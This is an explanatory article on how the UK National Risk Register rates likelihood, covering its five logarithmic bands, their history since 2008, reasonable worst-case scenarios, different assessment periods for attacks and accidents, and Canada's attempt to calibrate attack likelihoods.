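# Likelihood bands in national risk registers: how governments rate rare catastrophes and advanced AI

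## What a national risk register is and how to read its matrix

A national risk register is a government's published list of emergencies that could do serious harm to the country, with a rating of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Governments compile these lists for civil contingency planning, which means deciding in advance who will do what in a flood, an epidemic, a power failure or an attack. Because every entry has the same two ratings, planners can compare events that otherwise have little in common. They usually do this with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

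The UK government published its first National Risk Register (NRR) in 2008, according to the London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register*. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, issued the current edition on 14 July 2026. Its *National Risk Register 2026* page describes the NRR as the external version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Officials wrote the NRR more for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations than for households.

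### The duty to assess risk

The legal basis for much of this planning is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Under section 2, certain public bodies must "from time to time assess the risk of an emergency occurring". They must also maintain plans for continuing their own work during an emergency and for helping to prevent one. The fullest duties fall on Category 1 responders, which include the police, fire and ambulance services, local councils and parts of the health service. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or terrorist act that threatens serious damage to security.

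Under the Cabinet Office's statutory guidance on the duty, *Emergency Preparedness* (2012), responders who have assessed a risk must consider whether to change their plans. The duty does not cover trouble that falls short of an emergency. The percentages and grid come from the method that central government developed for its own assessment; Section 2 does not prescribe them.

Most of these responders are local, and a county fire service cannot estimate the chance of a pandemic or a national blackout by itself, so the assessment comes in three layers. The top layer is the NSRA, which central government shares with local planners although it is classified. The second is the NRR, which is public. The third is the community risk registers, in which local planners work out what the national risks mean for their own area. In England and Wales, local resilience forums write these registers. The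 forums are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies. England has 38 and Wales has four, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents under other names.

Local priorities differ. In the Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a short companion to the July edition, Derbyshire's planners list reservoirs, dams and wildfire in the Peak District as priorities, while Northamptonshire's list flooding, two main roads and the Silverstone motor-racing circuit. The national matrix can still be adapted for local use. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the same five likelihood bands, and its planners have added an overall rating for each risk, from low to critical.

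### Who scores a risk, and what the score is for

Each risk in the NSRA is owned by a lead government department, which deals with the subject from day to day and estimates the risk's likelihood and impact. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the estimates, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The experts come from government, industry, charities and universities.

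The previous edition, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2025), lists five tasks for the experts: to add to or refine the department's information, identify areas of uncertainty, help resolve inconsistencies in impact scores, improve how departments communicate impact, and point out long-term trends. None of the five mentions likelihood by name, although a panel that looks for uncertainty would presumably consider it.

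The owning department must also make sure that plans for the risk exist. The government uses this arrangement because it wants the people with the most relevant knowledge and powers to be in charge. However, this means a department rates dangers it will later have to answer for, and the expert panels are the obvious check on that.

To score the risks in the full assessment it finalised in autumn 2022, the Cabinet Office used 25,000 pieces of data and advice from hundreds of experts. The government has since moved to what it calls a dynamic process, in which departments reassess risks individually as the evidence changes. Two scores in the same edition may therefore date from quite different times.

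The Cabinet Office's press release for the July edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. Officials aim for a representative set of risks rather than a complete list, and they look for consequences that many of those risks share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of essential services. They then build general capabilities, such as national stockpiles and expert response teams, that would be useful whatever the cause. Responders may therefore have some preparation for an unlisted emergency if its effects resemble those of a listed one.

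NHS England, which runs the health service in England, bases its emergency planning on the NRR. In March 2026 its board asked how the organisation's priorities for emergency preparation matched its own risk registers, since cyber risk appeared on its top-level register and a pandemic did not. NHS England's *Risk management* explains that the NRR rates risks to the whole country, while the organisation's own registers focus on risks to the organisation.

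In *Are we ready?* (November 2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee judged that the country's resilience plans were largely out of date, because planners prepare for a power cut, a cyber attack or a water supply failure on its own, not for several at once or for one that sets off another. A matrix does not help much with this, because it plots each entry separately and has no square for two happening together.

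### Why a grid and not a ranking

The UK government has also used a simpler format. In 2010 the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, sorted the main risks to national security into three tiers. According to the government's *Fact Sheet 2*, officials looked up to 20 years ahead, judged the likelihood and impact of each risk, and gave most weight to those high on both. Four risks reached Tier 1: terrorism, hostile cyber attacks together with large-scale cyber crime, an international military crisis that drew in the UK, and a major accident or natural hazard such as severe coastal flooding or an influenza pandemic.

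A tier combines judgements of likelihood and damage. Ministers put a risk in Tier 2 or Tier 3 if they thought it less likely than the Tier 1 risks, less damaging, or both, and the tier does not show which. For example, an attack on the UK by another state with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was in Tier 2. Nobody can have thought such an attack would be mild, so ministers must have thought it improbable, but a reader has to work that out from general knowledge. A matrix shows likelihood and damage separately, so a reader can tell a rare catastrophe from a common nuisance.

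Each axis of the UK matrix runs from 1 to 5. The impact score combines several kinds of harm, including deaths, economic cost and disruption to services. Each likelihood score stands for a range of probabilities, called a likelihood band, from below 0.2% for a score of 1 to above 25% for a score of 5.

Both scales are logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the quantity instead of adding a fixed amount. The Cabinet Office puts the multiplier on the likelihood axis at about five, so a risk that scores 4 is about 25 times as likely as one that scores 2, not twice as likely. People used to marks out of five easily get this wrong, and the error is largest when they compare the two ends of the scale.

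### The July 2026 edition

The 2026 register has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials add another version of a risk when it would have very different effects or need different plans, and they mark the versions with letters. For example, coastal, river and surface water flooding are 53a, 53b and 53c. The linked scenarios appear to be these additional versions, because the letters on the matrix account for exactly eight of them.

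Five of the eight new entries concern computer systems, although the press release gives the total number of new entries as seven. Three are cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Two are failures without an attacker, namely the disruption of data infrastructure and "digital resilience failure". For the latter, officials drew on the global outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The other three new entries are interference in democratic processes, significant disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. The Cabinet Office removed the entry on Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies on them less.

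Data infrastructure appears twice because the Cabinet Office separates malicious risks, which are deliberate attacks, from non-malicious ones, which are accidents and natural events. Older British documents call them threats and hazards. Officials judge the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and that of non-malicious risks over five. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the attack has a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, scored as 3. The accidental disruption has the same likelihood score but an impact of 4, so the government rates the accident as more damaging than the attack.

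All 95 entries are acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuing pressures that wear down security, the economy or the way of life. The government has kept them out of the register since the 2020 edition, so they have no position on the matrix. The Cabinet Office's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) uses a different method to assess 26 of them, including climate change, antibiotic resistance and the effects of artificial intelligence.

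Some acute risks have no position of their own either. The matrix in the guide has 73 labels for the 95 entries, partly because officials combine the most sensitive risks into groups and plot the average. For example, "Conventional attacks on infrastructure" is a single point representing several scenarios. Its likelihood score fell from 4 to 3 between the 2023 and 2025 editions, but nobody outside government can tell from the point alone which scenarios had become less likely. The guide also mentions a conventional military attack on the UK mainland, which officials describe in the register but do not number on the matrix.

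### Reading one entry: the pandemic

The pandemic is risk 56. It scores 4 for likelihood, the band from 5% to 25%, and 5 for impact, which the Cabinet Office labels "catastrophic". The likelihood covers a five-year period because the risk is non-malicious. Both scores are for the reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of a risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen spreads around the world and up to half of the population falls ill.

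The government judges that a pandemic on that scale has between a one in twenty and a one in four chance of happening at least once in five years. The guide calls this likelihood "high". It is high compared with most of the register, but even at the top of the band there is a three in four chance that no such pandemic happens in those five years. The impact score is less precise. The top category for deaths on the 2025 scale starts at just over 1,000, and a disease that made half the country ill would probably kill far more people than that. Planners who need more detail on health can consult the Health Security Risk Assessment, a separate exercise that the public health agency, UKHSA, first published in 2026.

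The positions of other entries help to place this one:

| Entry | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (56) | 4 | 5 |
| Water infrastructure failure (38) | 4 | 5 |
| Terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places (3) | 5 | 4 |
| Low temperatures and snow (52) | 4 | 4 |
| High temperatures and heatwave (51) | 3 | 4 |

Water supply failure is in the same square as the pandemic because the Cabinet Office raised its impact score to 5 for this edition, after further analysis of how badly other services would suffer. Terrorist attacks in public places are rated as more likely, over a shorter period, but less damaging. A national power outage also has an impact score of 5, and officials describe its likelihood as low.

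A risk's position on the main matrix is a central estimate. In the register's individual entries, officials draw lines outwards from the plotted point to show their uncertainty. Digital resilience failure, for example, scores 4 on both axes, but Infosecurity Magazine reports a range from 1% to above 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. That range covers three of the five scores on each axis.

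## The five UK likelihood bands and how they have changed

The percentage ranges behind the five likelihood scores have not changed since the 2023 edition. The Cabinet Office's guide to the July 2026 register shows them along the edge of the matrix. The 2023 and 2025 editions also list them beside the verbal terms of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) yardstick, which gives British intelligence analysts a common vocabulary for probability. The terms in the last column below come from the 2025 edition.

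| Score | Chance in the assessment period | As "1 in N" | Yardstick terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1 in 4 | unlikely (25–35%); realistic probability (40–50%); likely or probable (55–75%); highly likely (80–90%); almost certain (95–100%) |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 20 to 1 in 4 | highly unlikely (5–25%) |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 | remote chance (0–5%) |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | remote chance (0–5%) |
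| 1 | below 0.2% | less than 1 in 500 | remote chance (0–5%) |

The boundaries between the five bands are 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, so the highest probability in each of the three middle bands is five times the lowest. Score 1 has no lower limit on the matrix, although officials have generally left out accidents and natural events with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, according to an internal method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Score 5 covers 25% to 100%, a fourfold range.

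The top likelihood band, a score of 5 out of 5, starts at a one in four chance. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains this low threshold by saying that all the risks in the NSRA are relatively unlikely events. That is a sensible reason if the aim is a usable grid, because five equal bands from 0 to 100% would put every risk that now scores 1, 2 or 3, and probably most of those that score 4, in the lowest band. The drawback is that an event with a 30% chance gets the same score as one that is almost certain. Terrorist attacks in public places score 5 in the July edition, for example, but the score alone does not show whether officials think such an attack is more likely than not.

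### What "five times as likely" means

The Cabinet Office's rule of thumb is that each score is approximately five times as likely as the one below. This holds for the midpoints of bands 2 and 3. The midpoint of band 2 (0.2% to 1%) is 0.6%, and the midpoint of band 3 (1% to 5%) is 3%, which is five times as high.

It can fail badly for a particular pair of risks, because a score gives only a range of likelihoods. If officials put one risk at 0.9% and another at 1.1%, the first scores 2 and the second scores 3, though the two are almost equally likely. Risks estimated at 0.21% and 4.9% also score 2 and 3, but the second is 23 times as likely as the first, close to the limit of 25 times for these two bands.

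How often the rule misleads depends on where the risks lie within their bands, which the scores do not show. If risks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of pairs in neighbouring bands would differ in likelihood by a factor of between 2.5 and 10. "Approximately five" therefore describes a typical pair fairly well, but it is a poor guide to any particular pair. Two risks with the same score can also differ by a factor of nearly five, so they may be further apart than two risks in neighbouring bands.

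The uncertainty grows with the distance between the scores. A score 4 risk is nominally 25 times as likely as a score 2 risk, but the actual factor could be anything from 5 to 125. The rule works even less well at the ends of the scale. A score 5 risk can be at most 20 times as likely as a score 4 risk, because no likelihood can exceed 100%, while the matrix sets no upper limit on how much likelier a score 2 risk may be than a score 1 risk.

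Readers can't tell from a change in score how much the underlying estimate changed. In the 2025 edition, the Cabinet Office raised the likelihood of disruption to global oil trade routes from 2 to 3. Officials may have raised their estimate from 0.9% to 1.1% after a small correction, or from 0.3% to 4% because they thought the world had become much more dangerous.

The logarithmic scale also distorts the averages that officials plot for grouped risks. If a group contains two attack scenarios scoring 2 and 4, the average is 3, which a reader will take to mean 1–5%. But the second scenario alone has at least a 5% chance, so the chance that at least one of them happens is also at least 5%. The plotted point is therefore too far to the left for a planner who wants to know whether any attack of that kind will occur. Officials seem to have been aware of a similar problem in 2017, when the Cabinet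 Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* estimated each group's position while "taking care not to undervalue the most serious risks". Registers from 2020 onwards describe the position simply as an average.

### The bands and the verbal yardstick

The yardstick has five terms for probabilities above 25%, where the register has only one score. Below 5%, the register has three scores for the range that the yardstick calls a "remote chance". This difference makes sense because intelligence analysts are often asked whether something will happen, so they need to distinguish "likely" from "almost certain". The register's compilers deal mostly with events that probably will not happen, and they need to know how improbable each one is.

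As a result, an event that analysts would call "unlikely" can have the highest likelihood score in the register. A pandemic is "highly unlikely" by the yardstick, but the Cabinet Office calls its likelihood "high" in the 2026 guide. Officials working from the same number could therefore give ministers very different impressions of the risk, depending on which term they used.

The yardstick also has no term for 35–40%, 50–55%, 75–80% or 90–95%. These gaps don't affect scoring, because all four fall inside the top band.

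The single term at the bottom is more of a problem, because it gives very little information about how likely the rarest attacks are. "Remote chance" covers everything from 0 to 5%, so a 4% chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance both count as remote, though the first is 400 times the second. According to the Cabinet Office's 2023 edition, officials use the yardstick to score malicious risks, but a "remote chance" of an attack could score 1, 2 or 3, so they also need a percentage. They estimate it by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, but they do not explain in the register how they choose a figure within the 0–5% range.

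### From a diagram without numbers to percentages

In the first register, in 2008, the Cabinet Office placed 12 groups of risks on a diagram whose horizontal axis was labelled "Relative Likelihood". The axis had no numbers or columns, so readers could see which of two groups officials thought more likely, but not by how much. Officials wrote that an exact comparison was impossible because each group contained several different risks. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010) took the same approach and described each group as a loose representation of specific risks in the classified assessment.

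The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2012) introduced numerical ranges for likelihood. It divided the likelihood of natural events and accidents over five years into five columns, from "between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000" up to "greater than 1 in 2". The upper limit of each of the first four columns was ten times the lower limit, compared with five times in the present bands.

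The numbers did not apply to deliberate attacks, which moved to a separate matrix with a scale of "relative plausibility" from low to high. HM Government's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) explains that two matrices better reflected the different method officials used to judge the likelihood of attacks. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2013), which has the same columns, warns that an attack of "high" plausibility does not necessarily have a better than 1 in 2 chance of happening. It still gives equal planning priority to anything in the top right quarter of either matrix.

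The "greater than 1 in 2" column appears to have been empty in both years. This supports the later explanation for the 25% threshold, because a top band starting at 50% was of little use if no accident or natural event on the matrix reached it.

By 2017 officials had removed the ranges from the matrix and numbered the columns from 1 to 5, but the bands had evidently not changed. The Cabinet Office required a non-malicious risk to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in five years, and stated that the probability rose roughly tenfold with each step. Four tenfold steps from 1 in 20,000 give 1 in 2,000, 1 in 200, 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, the same boundaries as in 2012 and 2013.

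The likelihood bands changed substantially in the 2020 edition. The Cabinet Office made each column five times as likely as the one before, judged likelihood over the next year instead of the next five, and put attacks and accidents back on one matrix. It had also begun to base the register on the NSRA instead of an older exercise, the National Risk Assessment. Officials acknowledged that changes to the likelihood and impact scales had moved some risks on the matrix since 2017. The change in what the columns meant was easy to miss because the matrix stayed the same size. Resilience First (2021), an organisation that promotes resilience in business, observed in January 2021 that the register "remains based on a 5×5 matrix".

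Three years later the Cabinet Office published the percentages now in use. Officials went back to assessing non-malicious risks over five years because they thought they could do so with confidence, and they assessed malicious risks over two years. The bands did not change in 2025 or 2026. The table covers every edition except the 2015 one.

| Edition | Likelihood bands | Period | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
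| 2008, 2010 | None; relative position only | 5 years | "Relative likelihood" |
| 2012, 2013 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000; to 1 in 200; to 1 in 20; to 1 in 2; greater than 1 in 2 | 5 years | "Relative likelihood"; "relative plausibility" for attacks |
| 2017 | Scores 1 to 5, each step roughly tenfold, from a floor of 1 in 20,000 | 5 years | "Likelihood"; "relative plausibility" for attacks |
| 2020 | Five columns, each five times the one before | 1 year | Likelihood of the reasonable worst-case scenario, for all risks |
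| 2023, 2025, 2026 | Below 0.2%; 0.2–1%; 1–5%; 5–25%; above 25% | 5 years; 2 for malicious risks | Chance of the scenario happening at least once |

### The same probability in different editions

An accident or natural event with a 0.1% (1 in 1,000) chance of happening in five years would have had no score in 2008 and 2010. In 2012 and 2013 it would have been in the second column, between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, and in 2017 it would have scored 2. Today it would score 1, which covers chances below 0.2%.

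In 2020, an event with a 0.1% chance over five years very probably scored 1. That chance is about 0.02% a year, so the event would have scored 2 only if the second column began at 0.02% or lower. Each boundary was five times the one before, so the fifth column would then have begun at 2.5% a year or lower. That is a tenth of today's threshold and seems far too low for the top of the scale.

The next table makes the same comparison for other probabilities. The figures for 2020 assume that the band boundaries were the same then as now, which the factor of five suggests, and that the chance is the same every year.

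| Chance in five years | 2012–2017 | 2020 (assumed boundaries) | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 30% | 4 | 4 | 5 |

On these assumptions, most of the risks in the table would have gained a point between 2020 and 2023 just because officials lengthened the assessment period. A higher score in the 2023 edition therefore does not by itself show that the country became more dangerous.

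The older and newer five-year scales share one boundary, at 5%. Some risks below 5% have lost a point even though their probability has not changed. Those between 0.05% and 0.2% have gone from 2 to 1, and those between 0.5% and 1% have gone from 3 to 2. Above 5%, risks between 25% and 50% have gone from 4 to 5. All other risks with an unchanged probability have kept their score.

The redesign also narrowed the range of likelihoods that the scores can distinguish. From 2012 to 2017, the boundaries between scores ran from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2, a 1,000-fold range. Now they run from 1 in 500 to 1 in 4, a 125-fold range. The bands in between are narrower, which helps separate the moderately unlikely risks that fill much of the register, but the scale distinguishes less among very rare ones. Under the old scale, a 1 in 1,000 risk scored one point more than a 1 in 10,000 risk, and now both score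 1. In 2012 and 2013, major transport accidents and major industrial accidents were in the two lowest columns. In the 2025 edition, the Cabinet Office gave a score of 1 to a large passenger ship accident and to five kinds of fire, explosion or toxic release at industrial sites and pipelines, so a reader cannot tell which of the six is most likely.

A score can also stay the same while the probability range it represents changes. Pandemic influenza was in the fourth column in 2013, and the broader pandemic scenario that replaced it scores 4 in 2026. The fourth column meant 5–50% over five years and a score of 4 now means 5–25%, so the top of the range has halved.

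Heatwaves, by contrast, fell from the fourth column in 2013, also at 5–50%, to a score of 3 now, at 1–5%. The new boundaries cannot explain the drop, because the 5% boundary did not move. Changes in the weather cannot explain it either, because the Cabinet Office writes in the 2026 guide that climate change has made extreme heat more likely in the UK. The most plausible explanation is that officials are now scoring a more extreme heatwave than they were in 2013.

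## What the percentage refers to: scenario, period and type of risk

The heatwave score could fall while extreme heat became more common because the percentage behind it covers only the reasonable worst-case scenario. In the 2025 edition, the Cabinet Office defines likelihood as the chance of that scenario occurring at least once in the assessment period. A reader therefore needs to know the scenario and the length of the period. The reader also needs to know whether the risk is malicious, because officials estimate the chance of an attack differently from the chance of a flood.

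A score reflects the chance that an event will happen "at least once", so it does not show how often the event will happen. This hardly matters in the lower bands, because an event with a 5% chance in five years will very rarely happen twice. It matters more in the top band. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, a 25% chance of at least one corresponds to an average of 0.29 events per period, and a 95% chance to an average of three. Responders can therefore face one risk about ten times as often as another when both score 5.

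Officials also have to decide what counts as one event. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry released a method paper from about 2016 for the National Risk Assessment, the older exercise behind the early registers. Under the paper's rules, an attack like the one in Mumbai in 2008 was a single event even though it lasted more than 24 hours, because it had one source and happened in one area. Many wildfires across a large area could also count as one event.

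### One scenario out of many

The chance of one scenario can never be higher than the chance that some event of that kind will happen, and it is often much lower. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) acknowledged that choosing one scenario to represent a group can hide the cumulative risk. For example, officials considered foot and mouth the most damaging exotic animal disease, but an outbreak of one of the many others was much more likely.

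The 2025 edition has separate entries for four animal diseases. The Cabinet Office gives a major outbreak of foot and mouth a 0.2–1% chance in five years, avian influenza and African swine fever 1–5% each, and African horse sickness less than 0.2%. If the outbreaks are independent, the chance of at least one of the four is roughly 2–11%. None of the entries scores more than 3 for likelihood, but the combined chance could fall in the next band up. The matrix doesn't plot this combined chance, so readers have to work it out themselves.

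The likelihood that officials quoted for a pandemic applied only to a very severe one. They noted in 2019 that milder pandemics were more likely.

### How officials choose the scenario

Hargreaves (2023), a senior Cabinet Office official, points out in *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* that the reasonable worst case is not the most likely form of a risk. The department that owns the risk drafts the scenario. According to a later method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also released, departments should use evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets and historical precedent. Every department has to describe a bad case so that the assessment does not compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

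A scenario must be specific enough to score but general enough to be useful for planning. In the 2016 method, "terrorism" was too broad, while an attack with a particular explosive at a particular site was too narrow. Officials preferred something like an explosive attack on a crowded place, since the consequences would be similar in a shopping centre and a busy street. They then described the outcome, which in the method paper's flood example is up to 360,000 properties under water for up to 14 days.

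Departments using that method also described two alternatives to the main scenario. The "upper range" was more damaging but less likely, so officials plotted it above and to the left of the main scenario. The "lower range" was milder and more likely, so they plotted it below and to the right. The following table uses invented probabilities to show why likelihood falls as severity rises.

| Flood scenario | Assumed chance in five years | Likelihood score today |
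|---|---|---|
| At least 100,000 properties | 10% | 4 |
| At least 360,000 properties | 3% | 3 |
| At least 1 million properties | 0.5% | 2 |

Every flood that reaches a million properties also reaches 360,000, so the larger flood cannot be more likely. All three scores could be correct for the same country and rivers. The choice of scenario determines which one appears in the register.

Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials are a real example. On the matrix in the Cabinet Office's guide to the July 2026 edition, smaller-scale attacks score 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, while medium-scale attacks score 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Larger-scale attacks have the top impact score and a likelihood below 1%.

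Deciding where "reasonable" ends is difficult. Officials discount "highly unlikely" variations, but the Cabinet Office does not attach a probability to that phrase. It can't have its yardstick meaning of 5–25%, because officials would then have to exclude the pandemic scenario and every other risk that scores 4 or less. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* avoids this conflict by using "extreme or implausible" instead. That wording is clearer, but it still leaves the cut-off to judgement.

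Two departments could therefore give equally dangerous hazards different likelihood scores because one chose a more extreme scenario. According to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Cabinet Office officials wrote in 2019 that the level of detail in their scenarios varied between types of risk, and they later asked the Royal Academy of Engineering how to make scenarios consistent and what could replace the reasonable worst case.

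### Five years for accidents, two for attacks

Anyone comparing a malicious risk with a non-malicious one has to allow for the different periods. Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *T* years without it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so the chance of at least one event is:

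P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

To go the other way, from a chance *P* over the whole period to an annual chance, the formula is:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 5% chance over five years is about 1.0% a year, and a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year. An accident assessed over five years and an attack assessed over two can therefore have the same percentage and be in the same column of the matrix, although the attack is about 2.5 times as likely in any one year. The next table converts all four boundaries between the bands to annual chances.

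| Boundary | Annual chance, non-malicious (five years) | Annual chance, malicious (two years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 13.4% |

An accident and an attack with the same annual chance can also fall in different columns. At 1.5% a year, an accident has a 7.3% chance in five years and scores 4, while an attack has a 3.0% chance in two years and scores 3. If risks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the attack would score one point lower than the accident in somewhat more than half of such pairs in the middle of the matrix.

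Readers can conclude little from two risks having the same score. The two data infrastructure risks in the July edition, for example, both have a likelihood of 5–25%. That is an annual chance of 1.0–5.6% for the accidental disruption and 2.5–13.4% for the cyber attack, so in a given year the attack could be 13 times as likely as the accident, or less than half as likely.

The Cabinet Office uses the shorter period for attacks because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The formula assumes a constant annual chance, so it needs care for the same reason. If the chance stayed constant, an attack with a 5% likelihood over two years would have a 12% likelihood over five. But a group planning attacks now may have broken up by the third year or found a better weapon. For hazards whose annual chance changes, such as those affected by climate change, the likelihood over the whole period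 is 1 minus the product of each year's chance of no event.

The period used in the 2020 register is less clear. The public text refers to the next year, but according to Hargreaves, the 2019 assessment it was based on used a two-year period for both kinds of risk. If the underlying percentages were for two years, the annual chances were about half what a reader of the 2020 edition would have thought.

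### How officials put a percentage on an attack

For floods, storms and industrial accidents, officials can usually start from models and records of past events. For attacks, they start from the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, because there are far fewer past attacks to count and attackers can change their plans in response to new defences.

In the 2016 method, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for intent and capability, except those for cyber attacks, which the Centre for Cyber Assessments handled. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure usually agreed the vulnerability scores. Together these scores gave the "plausibility" rating of the older registers. In an earlier public register, the Cabinet Office wrote that it assessed attacks "more subjectively" than accidents and natural events.

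The register gives no formula for how the three elements now become a percentage, but multiplying them is a natural way to think about it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some group attempts an attack in the next two years, a 20% chance that a group making the attempt has the necessary skills and materials, and a 50% chance that the target's defences then fail. The chance of a successful attack is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4%, which scores 3. If better security cuts the chance that the defences fail from 50% to 10%, the chance of a successful attack falls to 0.8%, which scores 2. In practice the three probabilities affect each other, because strong defences may persuade attackers not to try, or to choose another target.

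A plausibility score does not convert neatly into a percentage of this kind. *All Hazards Risk Assessment* (Bayne and Duncan, 2013), a report for Canada's defence research agency, describes a similar system that Canada once used. Experts rated technical feasibility, capability and intent in words, and the weakest element largely determined the overall rating. Three moderate ratings could produce a moderate result. But if "moderate" meant a 50% chance each time, multiplying the three would give only 12.5%.

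The Canadian ratings also depended heavily on precedent. "Moderate" capability required at least one documented case, and "very low" meant little or no evidence that anyone could carry out such an attack. An attack that nobody had yet tried would tend to get a low rating, even if it were easy.

British officials found a bias in the other direction when they first put all the risks into one assessment. They wrote in 2019 that malicious risks tended to be too far to the right of the matrix because of how intelligence analysts work, and that they had less confidence in these scores than in those for non-malicious risks. They planned to address this in later editions. The longer period for accidents may have offset some of the bias by raising their percentages relative to those for attacks, though the Cabinet Office gives another reason for using different periods.

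### Canada's attempt to calibrate the two kinds

In 2010 Canada's emergency management department, Public Safety Canada, wanted to show senior managers all types of risk on one graph. It already had a frequency scale for accidents and natural hazards, so the government's Centre for Security Science looked for a way to place attacks on the same scale.

The researchers worked with security and intelligence specialists to write nine fictitious attack scenarios, ranging from events that might happen once a year to ones that might happen once in 100,000 years. They sorted these into three groups of three, for high, medium and low likelihood. The specialists then compared the scenarios in each group two at a time, saying which was more likely and by how much.

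These comparisons gave only relative likelihoods, so the specialists also had to agree on an actual frequency for at least one scenario in each group. If they decided that scenario A would happen once in ten years and was five times as likely as scenario B, then B would happen once in 50 years. When all nine reference scenarios had a frequency, the specialists could estimate the likelihood of a real scenario by comparing it with these nine.

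The method is useful because people often find it easier to say which of two things is more likely than to give a percentage for either. But it still requires an absolute judgement. If the specialists' estimate for scenario A were wrong by a factor of ten, their estimate for B would be too, even if they had compared the two perfectly.

The centre considered its 2011–12 pilot successful, but Bayne and Duncan record that others in the government were less convinced. Intelligence experts preferred verbal scales for adaptive attackers and did not want to use probabilities for them at all. Transport Canada complained that the scoring was "based more on gut feelings than science" and might give senior managers false confidence. When experts from several agencies rejected the results of one calibration exercise, Public Safety Canada went back to the scores from its original workshops. It still plotted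 all the risks on one graph, with different colours for malicious and non-malicious risks.

Bayne and Duncan concluded that it was too early to tell whether calibration had tangible value, and recommended trying it for another one or two annual cycles. They advised the government to display the two kinds of risk separately in a future national assessment. The objections they collected show that specialists who knew the evidence well could not agree on where attacks belonged on a scale designed for accidents. The objections do not show that the calibrated numbers were wrong, since nobody had a long enough record of attacks to check them.

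The UK, by contrast, has moved from two matrices to one. The Cabinet Office argues that a common scale allows like-for-like comparison, and a minister with one budget for both floods and terrorism does need some way to compare them. Still, a one-point difference between a flood and a cyber attack is weaker evidence of a real difference than the same gap between two floods, because estimates for floods and cyber attacks use different methods and cover different periods.

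### Confidence ratings and uncertainty lines

Officials rate their confidence in the likelihood and impact scores based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis, and outside factors, such as world events, that could change the scores. According to Hargreaves, these ratings are meant to show where better evidence would help and to discourage decisions that rest on false confidence.

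Confidence is separate from likelihood, since officials can be very sure that something is improbable. In entries from the 2016 National Risk Assessment, which the inquiry released in 2024, the Cabinet Office had high confidence in its assessment of pandemic influenza because much was known about it and the experts agreed. It had low confidence in its assessment of emerging infectious diseases, where officials knew less and the experts agreed only somewhat. Even with high confidence, the influenza entry includes a warning that nobody can know the details of the virus and its effects in advance.

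In 2016, the upper and lower ranges in the public register represented alternative scenarios with different amounts of damage. By 2019, officials had replaced them with arrows that showed the uncertainty about a single scenario, and the current uncertainty lines on individual entries do the same. A line that extends far to the right means that the scenario may be much more likely than the central estimate. Officials do not state in the method chapter of the 2025 edition how sure they are that the true value lies within the lines, so a reader cannot treat them as, for example, a 90% interval.

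Wide uncertainty can also make the central estimate misleading. Suppose officials consider 0.3%, 3% and 30% equally plausible values for the chance of some disaster. The middle value, 3%, scores 3. But the overall chance, given what they know, is the average of the three, or about 11%, which scores 4. The average is higher than the middle value because 30% raises it far more than 0.3% lowers it. A planner who looks only at the plotted point may therefore underestimate a poorly understood risk.

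### Several sensitive risks in one point

Officials group risks that need similar capabilities, which loses even more information. In the 2025 edition, for example, the Cabinet Office describes conventional attacks on gas, electricity, civil nuclear and fuel infrastructure on separate pages but plots them as a single point on the matrix.

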